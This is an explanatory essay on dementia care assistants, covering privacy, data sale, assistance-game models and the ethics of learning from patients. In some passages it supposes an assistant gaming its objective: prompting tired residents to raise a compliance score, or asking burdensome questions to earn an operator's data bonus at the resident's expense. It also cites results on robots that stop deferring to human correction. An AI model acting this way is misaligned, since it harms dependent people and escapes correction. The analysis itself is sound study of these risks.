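# When care assistants benefit from learning about the people they serve

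## Who gains when a care assistant learns

Care assistants are robots, talking devices and programs that help, watch over or keep company with old, ill or disabled people. Some remind people to take medicine or drink water, some listen for falls, and some mostly make conversation. Interest in them comes largely from a shortage of human carers. According to the German Ethics Council's *Robotics for Good Care* (2020), about 3.4 million people in Germany received long-term care in 2017 from 1.15 million nursing staff and four to five million relatives, and forecasters expected the shortage of nurses to get worse.

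A care assistant has to learn at least a little about the person it serves, since a reminder to eat is no use at the wrong hour. But the same information can also be sold, or used to improve a company's product or train software for other people, and the person who supplies it may be unable to object. People who study and build these systems disagree about when such learning is part of good care and when it uses the person for someone else's benefit.

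### One household's record

Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026), in *Co-STAR*, placed a small talking robot in the homes of nine people with dementia for a week each. The robot led them through cognitive stimulation therapy, which uses pictures, sayings and conversation to exercise memory and language. One participant, given the pseudonym Julia, was a 77-year-old former literature officer. She talked about riding a motorbike as a child, which her husband had never heard about, and a picture of a flower led her to talk about her mother. She found the robot's American accent odd. She also asked, "Is my name going to be everywhere?" She stopped after three sessions. The paper doesn't use her real name, but it does include her age, her former job and some of her memories.

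A microphone picked up what participants said, software transcribed it and marked their answers right or wrong, and the researchers later studied the logs and recordings. Akinrintoyo and Salomons also counted 37 missed sessions and gave a reason for each. They list Julia's reason as loss of interest, but elsewhere in the paper they attribute her withdrawal to privacy. A designer would respond to loss of interest by making the robot livelier, and to privacy concerns by making it record less.

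Julia's robot collected no video, but others do. *The elderly and injured are using robots as home care support* (O'Brien, 2026) describes Brian Marquis, a 59-year-old in New Hampshire with a brain injury and dementia, whose wheeled robot prompts him to eat, drink, exercise and wash. Its software uses the robot's cameras and sensors around the home to work out where the robot is and who is in the room, and it prompts him to wash only after he has gone into the bathroom. If one robot did what both of these do, its record of a single morning could include a woman's memories of her mother, the times she entered each room, and every prompt she turned down.

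### Who can benefit from it

Julia herself is the first to gain. Before the robot arrived, participants told the researchers about their jobs, travels and hobbies, and the researchers wrote these details into the sessions. The effect was clearest with Ray, an 83-year-old geologist who found the exercises too easy but gave his longest answers when the robot asked about places where he had lived. This is personalisation, which means using what an assistant learns about a person to serve that same person. Secondary use is any use for a purpose, good or bad, other than that person's own care.

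Other patients benefit through secondary use, as Julia did when the robot in her home ran speech recognition software trained on other people's recordings. When Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2025), in *In-Home Social Robots Design for Cognitive Stimulation Therapy in Dementia Care*, tried an earlier prototype with five people with dementia, it frequently failed to recognise what they said. Standard speech software is trained mostly on fluent speakers, while people with dementia often pause, repeat themselves and leave sentences unfinished. Akinrintoyo, Abdelhalim and Salomons (2025), in *WhisperD*, therefore produced the software that Julia's robot ran by retraining a standard recogniser on about eleven hours of speech. Most of it came from a research archive of more than 300 people with dementia, and some from five people who had talked with the robot. In the most accurate version, errors fell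 from 39 to 24 per hundred words. This was measured on speakers whose recordings were not used in the training, so the improvement reached people who had not supplied the data.

The operator, the company or public body that runs the assistant and decides what happens to what it learns, also gains. A university lab gets publications and a better robot, while a company gets a better product to sell. Intuition Robotics makes ElliQ, a tabletop companion for older adults. Its *ElliQ Privacy Policy* (2025) lists purposes that include personalising the service, improving the product based on users' preferences, and identifying new customers. The Robot Report, a trade publication, describes the company using data from real conversations to improve ElliQ. The company's software also turns conversations into scores that show health professionals how well a user manages everyday tasks.

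The last candidate is the assistant's own objective, the quantity that developers train or set a system to maximise. The University of New Hampshire's *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Helping Participants Stay Independent at Home* lists ensuring that people comply with prompts as one of the robot's functions. Suppose a developer trained a robot to increase the share of prompts that a person follows. Each refusal would lower the score, and anything the robot learned about how to get a yes would raise it. Data for such a score already exist. In *Remindful* (2026), a trial of a reminder system for people with dementia, researchers logged how many reminders the system delivered and how many of them people acknowledged. One home received 979 reminders in eight weeks, or more than 17 a day. It is easier to count acknowledgements than to find out whether the person then did the task, such as drinking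 water.

Families gain too. Brenda Marquis can now leave her husband with the robot and go out for groceries or a game of mahjong, though this comes mostly from the robot's help and only indirectly from what it learns.

### Three channels

Learning is least troubling when the assistant builds a model of one person and uses it for that person. Sensi, a company whose software listens for trouble in clients' homes, explains in *Care Unfiltered* that a long silence means something different for a sociable client than for one who usually sleeps, so the software compares what it hears with "an individual's established baseline". The data for such a model can stay in the home, as it did in Akinrintoyo and Salomons's week-long trial, which stored its data on equipment inside each home. Operators can also keep less data. According to CITRIS's *SafelyYou*, a camera system that detects falls among people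 with dementia saves only the video of falls, deletes the rest within 60 seconds and records no sound.

A shared model, by contrast, learns from many people and then serves all of them. Sensi also has a shared model, which now runs in tens of thousands of homes. Nurses, social workers and therapists annotated thousands of hours of data to teach it to distinguish, for example, a fall from a dropped object. The baseline that protects one client therefore depends on a model trained on other people's data. Many products probably combine a personal baseline with a shared model in this way, which makes it hard to say that any given recording was used only for the benefit of the person in it. It is also hard to withdraw from a shared model. An operator can delete a woman's recordings, but that does not undo the changes that training on them made to the model.

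In the remaining channel, the data itself goes to another organisation. Intuition Robotics says it does not sell users' personal information, but it reserves the right to share anonymised information with partners, research groups, universities and advertisers. If another company buys the firm, the buyer receives the personal data as one of the firm's assets.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Order of Decision* (2025) gives an idea of what the outright sale of personal data looks like, though it does not connect the data to any care assistant. It concerns Datamasters, a Texas broker that bought and resold lists of people for targeted advertising. The company's Alzheimer's list held 435,245 postal addresses and 247,113 phone numbers, and prices for its consumer lists started at $40 per thousand names. The agency fined the company $45,000 for failing to register as a data broker.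 Michael Macko, the agency's head of enforcement, told Infosecurity Magazine (*California Shuts Down Health Data Resales By Unregistered Brokers*) that reselling such lists was "a recipe for trouble" because the wrong buyer could use them for more than advertising. The order shows that there is a market for knowing who has dementia, and a care assistant's records would contain that and much more.

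### Two senses of gain

People often say that a firm and its software both "benefit" from learning, using the word in two different senses. A firm gains income or a better product. A trained system gains only in the sense that it scores higher on its objective, which doesn't imply that it wants or enjoys the score. The German Ethics Council notes that many people doubt whether it makes sense to describe a robot's reactions as mental states. It adds that a self-learning robot can find means its developers did not expect, while people still choose the goals.

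An incentive, as used here, is something an agent or firm would do because it advances the agent's objective or raises the firm's income. This definition doesn't depend on motives or feelings, so a system with no inner life can still have incentives that cause trouble. For example, if developers train a system to raise compliance, its prompts may drift towards the hour when a person is tired and gives in.

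Either kind of incentive can exist without the other. The researchers had generated all the lines for Julia's robot in advance, so it had little room to optimize for a score, but recordings from a scripted robot can still improve the next version. A public lab that earns nothing from its robot could train it to maximize a badly chosen score. A ban on selling data would not fix that problem, and an operator could still sell data from a robot with a well-chosen objective.

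Learning sometimes also requires exploration, which means trying an option whose result is uncertain, partly to learn from it. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *My parents dementia felt like the end of joy* describes a researcher who visited every week through one summer, tested small adjustments to a robot's manner, and noted whether people smiled, copied its gestures, told parts of their life story, or got bored and annoyed. Human carers also explore when they try a new breakfast or a different time for a walk. When a trial goes badly, the person receiving care is the one who suffers, and it matters a good deal whether the lesson benefits her or somebody else.

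### Why dependence matters

Nearly everyone with a phone gives data to companies, but a care assistant's user may be a dependent person, meaning someone who relies on another's help for basic daily needs and cannot easily refuse or leave the helper.

The same machine collects the data and provides the help, so a person who refuses the first loses the second. Brian Marquis told O'Brien that he cannot remember to wash and that the robot "just kind of set me free almost". If he objected to the cameras, he would have to give that up. He would also need another source of help, and his wife started looking into robots because the couple could not recruit enough home care. The German Ethics Council observes that even people who have agreed to monitoring are not always sure where and when a system records them. Under ElliQ's policy, using the device counts as agreeing to the whole document, and anyone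 who disagrees with any term may not use it. Someone whose memory is failing would find it hard to read and assess all of those terms.

Bargaining is perhaps the least noticed of these difficulties. Outside care, people have begun to get something in return for recordings of ordinary work. Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities* reports on a lab that repairs people's homes for free and uses video of the repairs to train robots. Zhou's *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings* (2026) reports that the robotics industry in China is mobilising large numbers of people to collect training data. A householder can weigh the free repair against a plumber's bill, but a person with dementia whose robot records how she eats and washes can rarely negotiate what she gets in return. The German Ethics Council says people in need of care are in a "comparatively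 weak position" to press their claims, and warns against letting them become an "uncontrolled test bed" for new technology.

A dementia diagnosis does not show how much a person depends on others, though. All nine people in the home study had enough capacity to give informed consent. Gideon, who was 78, completed eight sessions without help, complained about the pictures of politicians and asked to keep the robot for longer. Martha joined because she wanted to help others through dementia research. Julia did stop using the robot, but her partner called himself "the driving force behind trying it". Priscilla, who was 94, could use the robot only on days when her daughter was there to work it. People depend on others to different degrees, often on a relative who may be keener on the robot than they are.

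### Three views and what divides them

One view is that learning about a person is part of caring for her, since nobody can meet a need without noticing it. Another is that assistants should learn for everyone's benefit, because people whose care relies on information from earlier patients owe the same to later patients. Opponents of this second view argue that learning about a person for purposes other than her own care exploits her, however useful the results. They draw on care ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that starts from relations of dependence.

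Part of the disagreement is about who benefits. The argument from what patients owe each other looks fairly strong if recordings like Julia's mostly produce speech software that understands people like her, but weak if they mostly help a company find customers. It also matters whether having a stake in learning changes how the operator or the machine treats someone, for instance by prompting more often or continuing after a refusal. If it doesn't, much of the charge of exploitation would be reduced to a complaint about who shares in the proceeds.

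The views also differ on consent. Julia could say what worried her and act on it, but a person at a later stage of dementia may only turn away from the screen. It is not obvious how an operator should interpret that, or whether anyone else may consent on that person's behalf.

Finally, some hope that design can remove the problem. A strict ban on secondary use would have answered Julia's worry, but it would also have excluded those five earlier speakers from the training that helped the robot understand her. Other proposals change the assistant's objective instead, so that it gains nothing by experimenting on the person it serves or changing what she wants. Most of these rely on the person to correct the assistant when it goes wrong, which a dependent person may not be able to do.

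## The view that learning about a person is part of caring for them

Even a kind helper who does not know what someone wants will serve her badly, for example by getting her up too early or leaving her all afternoon in front of a programme she has never liked. *CARE BASED ON PREFERENCES* (Roes, Purwins and colleagues, 2019) treats knowing each person's preferences as a requirement of a professional carer's job. Care ethics includes a similar requirement, called attentiveness. If it applies to nurses, it presumably applies to care assistants too.

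Carers who have known someone for a long time still need to learn about them. In *Making Preference Assessments More Acceptable and Effective for People with Dementia*, Bigwood, Staples and Sharp (2026) offered books, puzzles and other pastimes to four care-home residents aged 80 to 96 and recorded what they chose. The carers had done well, naming six of the seven favourites that the residents named themselves. But Dorothy and her carers had all said she liked drawing, and in the sessions she preferred a puzzle, colouring and Scrabble. Nobody had mentioned puzzles. Luka's carers had listed cards, which turned out not to be a favourite.

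People with dementia also have the most to lose if nobody learns from them directly. *Supporting Persons With Severe Dementia in Communicating Their Preferences* (Burshnic and Bourgeois, 2020) reports that they are less likely than other nursing home residents to take part in care-planning interviews, because communication is difficult, and that they therefore risk impersonal treatment.

All this shows that an assistant should learn about the person it serves. Defenders of the view can go further and use a mathematical model called the assistance game to argue that a machine's reason to learn can come entirely from that person's own good.

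### The assistance game

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe a game in which a human and a robot act in the same world. A parameter, θ (theta), represents what the human wants by specifying how much each outcome is worth to her.

1. Chance draws θ and a starting state of the world from a probability distribution that both players know. The human sees θ and the robot does not.
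2. Both players see the current state, and each chooses an action.
3. Both receive the same reward, R(state, human's action, robot's action; θ). Since it depends on θ, it measures how well things went by the human's standards.
4. Each player sees what the other did, the world moves to a new state, and they choose again. A discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

A pair of strategies is best if it has the highest expected total of discounted rewards. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates them as it watches the human act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that in at least one best pair, the robot relies only on these probabilities and the current state, so it doesn't need to remember the rest of the history.

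The robot is not rewarded for learning itself. A fact about the human raises its score only if it leads to an action that is better for her, and this gives the robot a reason to learn. The model also keeps what she wants separate from what the robot wants. A robot that sees someone reach for coffee every morning should learn to make coffee but, as the paper points out, we don't want the robot to want coffee.

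The human also has a reason to teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples, she makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But the robot might then conclude that she cares mainly about paperclips and make 90 of them. Those would be worth 46.8 to her, while 50 of each would be worth 50. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.04 but shows the robot that she has almost no preference.

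For years researchers could solve such games only when there were fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, where there were more than 10^400 possible goals. On average, a simulated player working alone took 200 building actions and finished 71% of the house. With the assistant, it took 158 actions and finished 80%. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant. The assistant responded to corrections too. When it had built the walls too tall and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

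However, software can count the wrong blocks in a house by comparing it with a blueprint, and there is no similar standard for a good day in a nursing home.

### When a question is worth asking

For example, an assistant and a resident share a reward, and the assistant has to wake the resident. The resident wants to get up at 7 with probability 0.6 and at 9 with probability 0.4. Being woken at the right time is worth 10 to her, and at the wrong time 0.

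If the assistant acts without asking, it should wake her at 7, which gives her an average reward of 0.6 × 10 = 6. If it asks the evening before and she answers correctly, she gets 10 − *c*, where *c* is the reward she loses by dealing with the question. The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning a fact first, which here is 10 − 6 = 4, so asking is right only if *c* is below 4. If *c* is 6, asking would leave her with 4 instead of 6, so an assistant that shares her reward wakes her at 7 without asking.

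Now suppose the operator wants to train a shared model on the answers, and adds a bonus of 3 to the assistant's score for each one. The resident gets none of the bonus. At *c* = 6, asking scores 4 + 3 = 7, which is more than 6, so the assistant asks. She ends up with 4 instead of 6, although nobody meant her any harm. The assistant asks and leaves her worse off whenever *c* is between 4 and 7.

The bonus also leads the assistant to keep asking after it has learned the answer. If *p* is the probability of the more likely waking time, acting without asking gives her 10*p*, so asking benefits her only if *c* is below 10(1 − *p*). With the bonus, the assistant asks even when *c* is up to 3 above that limit, whatever the value of *p*.

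| Probability of the likelier time | Asking is in her interest if *c* is below | With the bonus, the assistant asks if *c* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 3 |

Suppose a question burdens her by 2 points. Without the bonus, the assistant stops asking once it is more than 80% sure. With the bonus it never stops, because even when it is certain, asking scores 10 − 2 + 3 = 11 and acting without asking scores 10. A question every evening for a year would burden her by 730 points, a fifth of the 3,650 that a year of well-timed mornings is worth to her.

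A defender of learning as care can accept all of this, because the argument only covered an interest in learning that comes from the resident's reward, and the bonus comes from somewhere else. But this is a large concession, since an operator usually has some use for the answers. The defence then depends on the operator keeping that use out of the score that determines when the assistant speaks.

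### What a question costs

Nobody has measured *c* on the same scale as the benefit of a well-timed morning, but there is evidence that it is often above zero. *How is autonomy supported for people with dementia* (van der Weide, Lovink and colleagues, 2025) draws on 24 interviews and eight observations in four Dutch nursing-home units. Staff kept asking about preferences even when they knew a resident well, to avoid presuming, and the frequent questions sometimes tired residents. One relative said that "someone else making an educated guess" brought her mother peace of mind. Bigwood and colleagues quote a participant in an earlier study who objected, "Why are you asking me again?"

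These carers had no bonus to earn and were asking out of respect. Many residents do want a say, so a proper figure for *c* would subtract whatever a person gains from being consulted. For a lonely person, *c* could even be negative. Nina, a 91-year-old in the study by Bigwood and colleagues, told the researchers, "No one here talks to me." An assistant might reasonably ask her about breakfast even when it already knows the answer, because she likes the conversation. The extra question then raises her reward, which the operator's bonus never does.

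The way a question is asked also affects how hard it is on the person. After some ordinary sessions with four residents, Bigwood and colleagues adapted their approach. They told Dorothy that she would not offend anyone by disliking an item, and chatted with 96-year-old Anna for ten minutes before starting. All four residents showed more signs of happiness in the adapted sessions, though the rates were low throughout and the study was small. Anna's rate rose from between 0.2 and 0.3 signs a minute to between 0.4 and 0.5, and the few signs of confusion that she and Dorothy had shown disappeared. Burshnic and Bourgeois interviewed 21 residents with severe dementia, both with and without photographs and written cues, and the residents asked for clarification less often when they had the cues.

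Another way to spare people is to ask fewer, better questions. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies robot arms that learn from human demonstrations. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup upright but forget how close it passes to people. Standard methods treat the careless part of the demonstration as evidence of what the person wants, then waste questions correcting the mistake. The new method identifies the neglected features, discards what the demonstration seemed to show about them, and asks the person to choose between two movements that differ in those features. In simulation it beat the standard method by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, and by 30.8% in the best case.

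They then tested it with 12 people whose average age was 23.8. Better-chosen questions and a short explanation of what the robot was unsure about each improved what the robot learned. Only the explanation made the task feel less demanding, and some participants disliked having to concentrate on one feature. The approach looks promising for care, where asking even one fewer question helps, but a 90-year-old with dementia may find it hard to compare two simulated arm movements.

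Care assistants make suggestions as well as asking questions, and suggestions take effort to judge. A woman who eats alone in her room can probably decide whether to have tea in the lounge, but a lunch club across town is harder to consider, and she may say no simply because it is too much to think about. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) models this by assuming that people are more likely to accept a proposal the more it improves things for them, and more likely to refuse it the further it is from their present situation. Its planner looks two proposals ahead and calculates what each possible answer would reveal.

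They tested the planner on simulated users, with 200 runs per condition. When proposals were hard to judge, it reached the user's preferred goal in 51.5% of runs, compared with 21.5% for a planner that learned about the individual but looked only one step ahead, and 20.0% for one that assumed an average user. When proposals were easier to judge, the planner had no advantage. In another task, it always began with a modest proposal, and the user's answer would reveal which goal they preferred. It succeeded in 81.5% of runs, compared with 55.0% for the one-step planner.

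Zhu and colleagues also proved that the proposals that reveal most about how hard someone finds judging are ones she is more likely to refuse than accept. This makes a refusal useful to the assistant, which is a little uncomfortable when the person refusing is tired and cannot leave. Their planner's score counts only how good the final outcome is for the user. The effort of judging affects what she accepts but is not subtracted from the score, which amounts to setting *c* to zero in the waking example. A designer could easily subtract it, but until someone does, the score gives no credit for sparing her a difficult proposal that the planner predicts she will refuse.

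### Whether the reward is really hers

The assistance game assumes that the robot's reward is the human's own. A developer has to base that reward on things a machine can record, and in dementia, obvious measures such as whether a person accepts an offer can mislead. Dorothy chose a drawing pad and pens in one session but had not used them when the researchers came back. She was also quick to offer her visitors tea, and they suspected that she had picked some items to avoid offending them. An assistant rewarded for accepted offers would have kept bringing her pens. Staff said that Luka, too, often took things up to please people.

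One reply is that a developer can treat a person's choices as evidence about the reward rather than as the reward itself. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) list three principles behind assistance games in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*: the robot's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain about them, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. On these principles, Dorothy's unused pens are evidence that her earlier choice did not reflect her preferences, and a bored expression would be too.

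Using several kinds of evidence helps. In the ordinary sessions Anna hardly touched anything and never picked up the book, which an assistant might have taken for a lack of interest in reading. But she had wanted company first, and after ten minutes of conversation she spent 58% of the average session with the book. Somebody still has to decide how to weigh a smile against a refusal, and a resident with advanced dementia is unlikely to be the one who decides. As her condition progresses, the "human's reward" in the model increasingly becomes other people's estimate of it.

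### Whether her answers are informative

In the waking example, the resident always answered correctly. Suppose instead that she gives the right time with probability *q*, whichever time she wants. If *q* is 0.8, following her answer is worth 8, so the value of information falls from 4 to 2. If *q* is 0.6, the value of information is zero, because her answer is no more reliable than the assistant's first guess. The operator's bonus stays at 3 per answer, so the assistant will keep asking even if her answers give no information about what she wants, as long as the burden of each question on her is less than 3.

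Politeness can have the same effect. If a resident agrees to whatever time the assistant suggests, the assistant learns nothing about her preference from her answer. Severe dementia does not necessarily make residents' answers uninformative. Burshnic and Bourgeois played their interviews to ten judges who did not know the residents, and the judges found what the residents said clear and understandable overall.

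A person can also give a good signal that the machine fails to use. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a human and a robot who build one of two shapes out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The shape the human wants needs the next block at the side, while the other shape needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. If the robot assumes that people simply get on with the task, it expects a human who wants the first shape to place a block at the side with certainty, and one who wants the second to do so with a probability of one half. Seeing the human place a block at the side therefore only doubles the odds of the right shape. A robot that starts with a probability *b* for the right shape ends up with 2*b*/(1 + *b*). If it starts at 0.30, it ends up at 0.46, so it still favours the wrong shape and puts the last block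 on top.

If the human had put her block on top, the robot would have completed the wrong shape from the other direction. If it starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong goal, nothing she does can stop it. A care assistant that is confident in a mistaken first impression of a resident could be just as hard to correct, and it could easily form such an impression from other residents' data.

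Lazarski and Fernández Fisac fix the problem by having the robot treat a person's actions as deliberate signals. Someone who wanted the other shape would have put her block on top to make that clear, so the robot can infer which shape she wants from a block at the side. This assumes that the person thinks about what her actions will tell the robot, which may be hard for someone with dementia. They reply that even when the assumption is false, such a robot responds more to what a person does and so leaves her with more control. That seems right for a resident who pushes a cup away, but the robot may also read a message into a movement that meant nothing.

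Benavoli and colleagues proved that people forced to choose between options they cannot compare will look irrational, because they may choose differently the next time. Earlier work on assistance games had found that a robot has less reason to defer to a person if it is very certain what she wants and treats her as irrational. Together, these results suggest that a care assistant could go wrong by making a person choose between two activities, getting different answers on Monday and Thursday, and giving her answers less weight from then on. Accepting "I don't mind" as an answer would avoid part of this problem. Benavoli and colleagues also show that when people are less than fully rational, a robot will stay under their supervision only if it explicitly tracks its uncertainty about what they want.

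### Whether her wants hold still

The standard game fixes θ at the start and lets the human see it. Both assumptions affect whether a question is worth asking. At *c* = 6 it was wrong to ask about a single morning, but if the resident's answer holds for a month, one question loses her 6 and gains her 4 on each of 30 mornings, or 120 in all. If her wishes change from day to day, the assistant has to ask again or go back to guessing. Dementia could make this worse if questions become more tiring and answers go out of date sooner.

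The evidence on how fast people's wants change is mixed and mostly indirect. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed a group of frail older people, initially 82, for 24 weeks. At least 80% gave stable ratings to the importance of five goals, such as comfort and independence, but only 61% did so for extending life. These people did not necessarily have dementia, and broad goals probably last longer than specific tastes, such as a liking for Scrabble. Burshnic and Bourgeois asked their residents the same questions a week apart and found that pictures and written cues did not make the answers significantly more consistent. However, Bigwood and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people with dementia showed stable preferences when researchers watched what they chose.

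Sometimes a person does not yet know what she likes, for instance when she has just moved into a home with unfamiliar food and activities. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied this case with simulated people in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. In each of 50 rounds, the person asked for one of four options, and the robot decided which one she got. Each option gave a reward with its own unknown probability. The person saw whether she received a reward, while the robot saw only her requests. Chan and colleagues measured regret, the total reward lost by not choosing the best option every time.

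One simulated person followed a crude rule of staying with an option after a success and switching after a failure. With a robot that understood this, her regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy for someone without help. The rule is poor on its own, but it works well with a robot because the robot can tell from each request how the last round went. When the robot wrongly assumed that she already knew her favourite, her regret doubled. For most of the learning strategies tested, that mistake made the robot worse than no help. A new care home resident, for example, might try porridge, find it acceptable and ask for it again. An assistant that serves whatever she requests most often may never discover that she would have preferred eggs.

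The crude rule depends on remembering the last round, which a person with dementia may be unable to do. An assistant could partly make up for this by watching her reaction while she eats, but it would then have to interpret her expressions again.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a person and an assistant can do if they learn to work together over many rounds. In each round, the human sees what she wants and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The benchmark for their total reward is about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No fast algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless a standard conjecture about computation is false. Over *T* rounds, the paper's algorithms fall short of the benchmark by an amount that grows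 roughly as *T*^(3/4), or as the square root of *T* if the human and assistant share a code from the start. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks slowly towards zero. Halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many with the shared code.

These guarantees cover the worst case, and real pairs may do much better. They are still hard to apply to a nursing home. The model assumes that the human also runs an algorithm, which uses the whole record of her past preferences to decide how to act, and that the assistant learns the true reward after every round. And at one waking a day, 16 times as many rounds can easily take longer than the rest of a resident's life.

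The model allows her wants to change, provided the order of the changes is fixed before play begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that if her wants can change in response to her past interactions with the assistant, there are fundamental limits on what any assistant can learn. Those limits are likely to apply to people in care to some extent. For example, a resident whom an assistant has woken at 7 for three months may well have come to want to get up at 7.

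## The view that each patient's care should help the system serve others

In the waking example, the operator earned 3 bonus points for each answer and the resident got none of them. Suppose instead that the 3 points measured the benefit to other residents, whom the shared model now wakes at better times. A question that burdens her by 2 would then do more good than harm, even if she gained nothing. Someone who counted everybody's welfare equally would tell the assistant to ask. Since the 1970s, the rules of medical research have mostly forbidden burdening a person for the benefit of others without that person's consent, though some prominent bioethicists think the rules are too restrictive.

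### The duty to contribute

*An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System* (Faden, Kass, Goodman and colleagues, 2013) begins with the harm that ordinary medicine does. It cites evidence that American adults receive only about half of the treatments that guidelines recommend, and that medical mistakes kill several hundred thousand people a year. Its most telling example is a programme to prevent infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors put into large veins in intensive care. The programme saved thousands of lives, but worries about research ethics almost stopped hospitals from expanding it. Few people raised similar worries about the roughly 30,000 Americans who die unnecessarily of these infections each year.

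They blame the sharp line that regulators draw between research, which needs special review, and treatment, which doesn't. In a learning health care system, hospitals would continually study their routine care and change it based on what they found. According to The Hastings Center's *Experts Propose Overhaul of Ethics Oversight of Research* (2013), one of the people calling for this change was the main architect of the existing framework.

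Faden and colleagues list seven obligations. Six require clinicians, researchers, hospitals and those who pay for care to respect patients' rights and dignity, respect clinicians' judgment, give each patient the best care, avoid burdens unrelated to treatment, reduce unjust inequalities, and keep learning. The seventh falls on patients, who should contribute to the common purpose of improving care. Earlier codes of research ethics had never emphasised such a duty.

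They give two reasons for it. First, everyone has an interest in good, affordable health care, but nobody can secure it alone, and finding out what works takes information from nearly everyone. Second, patients benefit from what doctors learned from earlier patients, so they owe a proportionate return to later ones. On this view, money cannot settle the debt. A patient's fees and taxes may pay for a study, but they don't show how she responded to a drug. The second argument fits Julia's robot well, because it understood her better thanks to other researchers' recordings of the speech of hundreds of people with dementia.

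The duty covers only low-burden activities, such as joining a patient registry, letting researchers review records with the names removed, and talking to staff about how care could improve. Even these are obligatory only if they are reasonably likely to improve care and the data are secure. Patients have no duty to join a trial of a new device, and researchers may run one only with participants' informed consent. For cases in between, Kass argues in slides published as University of Michigan's *Ethics for a learning health* that the more a project compromises the first four obligations, the more oversight and permission it needs. Hospitals would also have to tell patients what they were studying and give examples of how earlier studies had improved care.

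A care assistant could collect some data on these terms, such as a count of how many reminders people acknowledge, with names removed, which is much like the data in a hospital registry. Video of a man washing is different, even if the operator stores it securely. Faden and colleagues say that many decisions, such as how often to repeat a simple laboratory test, are unlikely to involve anything a patient values deeply, but few people would say the same about putting a camera in their bathroom.

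The proposal has critics. *Ethical issues in biomedical research using electronic health records* describes it as a turn away from the principle that the individual's interest comes first, and towards the public good. In The Incidental Economist's *The learning health care system*, a health policy blogger reads one of Faden and colleagues' pieces as setting out a moral framework without arguing for it, but acknowledges that they may have missed something. That criticism would be too harsh if applied to the 2013 framework, because its reciprocity argument does give patients a reason to contribute. How much they owe is much less clear. Faden and colleagues ask for a proportionate return but don't explain how to measure it, so a woman with dementia would have no way to tell whether a week of recordings was enough. Other scholars have done little to answer this question. *An Analysis of the Learning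 Health System in Its First Decade*, a review of the field, found only eight papers that focused on ethics, most of them from the same 2013 special issue.

### Practising on patients

Hospitals already use patients' care to benefit other patients when they train doctors. Every surgeon has a first patient, and a patient who insists on an experienced surgeon is relying on earlier patients who accepted a less experienced one. Practice on models and simulators helps, but trainees eventually need to operate on living people. A supervisor stands by to limit the risk, and the trainee goes on to treat people with similar illnesses. Patients can usually refuse a student without losing their treatment.

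The best-known dispute about the limits of this arrangement concerns pelvic examinations. For decades, medical students in several countries practised these on women under anaesthetic who had not explicitly agreed. Defenders argued that anyone who chose a teaching hospital had accepted being part of its teaching, that the examination added almost no physical risk, and that students would learn less if many women refused. Opponents replied that the examination did not benefit the woman and that she could not object. In April 2024 the US health department told hospitals to get written consent first.

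Almost everyone in this dispute accepted that students had to learn the examination, but they disagreed about whether a real need and a low physical risk made asking patients unnecessary. The case for not asking seems to fail on Faden and colleagues' terms, because an intimate examination affects a patient's dignity even when it carries no medical risk. A person with dementia who doesn't realise that a robot is recording her is in a somewhat similar position, because even though she is awake, she can't object to something she hasn't noticed.

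### The companies' case

Devanthro, a company in Munich, makes a humanoid robot called Robody. It is 1.65 metres tall, wears clothes and has a moving face. Each arm can lift only 1.5 kg, enough to pour tea or hand someone their medicine. A remote worker in a virtual reality headset sees through its cameras and moves its hands. Devanthro's *Building Humanoids For Real Homes* argues that every company is years away from a robot that can manage alone in an ordinary home, so the quickest route is to put robots in homes now, with people controlling them, and automate the work gradually. "Every teleoperation session creates training episodes," the company writes. More homes provide more data, which make the robot more independent, so it can go into more homes.

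CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes this loop in a project that the EU is funding under a 2026 call. The robot's software attempts a task while a monitor estimates how uncertain the software is. When the estimate passes a set threshold, a remote worker takes over, and the remote work in customers' homes continuously trains the software. Developers set the threshold using conformal prediction, in which they test the system on cases with known answers and choose a cut-off that keeps the error rate below a chosen limit. That limit is guaranteed only if new cases resemble the test cases, so it may not hold in an unfamiliar home. This gives the company another reason to collect data from many different homes.

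As the software improves, one remote worker can supervise several robots. If the worker costs €24 an hour, labour costs €24 per hour of care with one robot and €4 with six. What the robots learned in people's homes therefore saves €20 per hour of care, and the operator decides how much of that saving to pass on in lower prices. According to CORDIS, the project aims to provide round-the-clock support at a fraction of the hourly cost of traditional care, and its milestones include a baseline for data governance and ethics.

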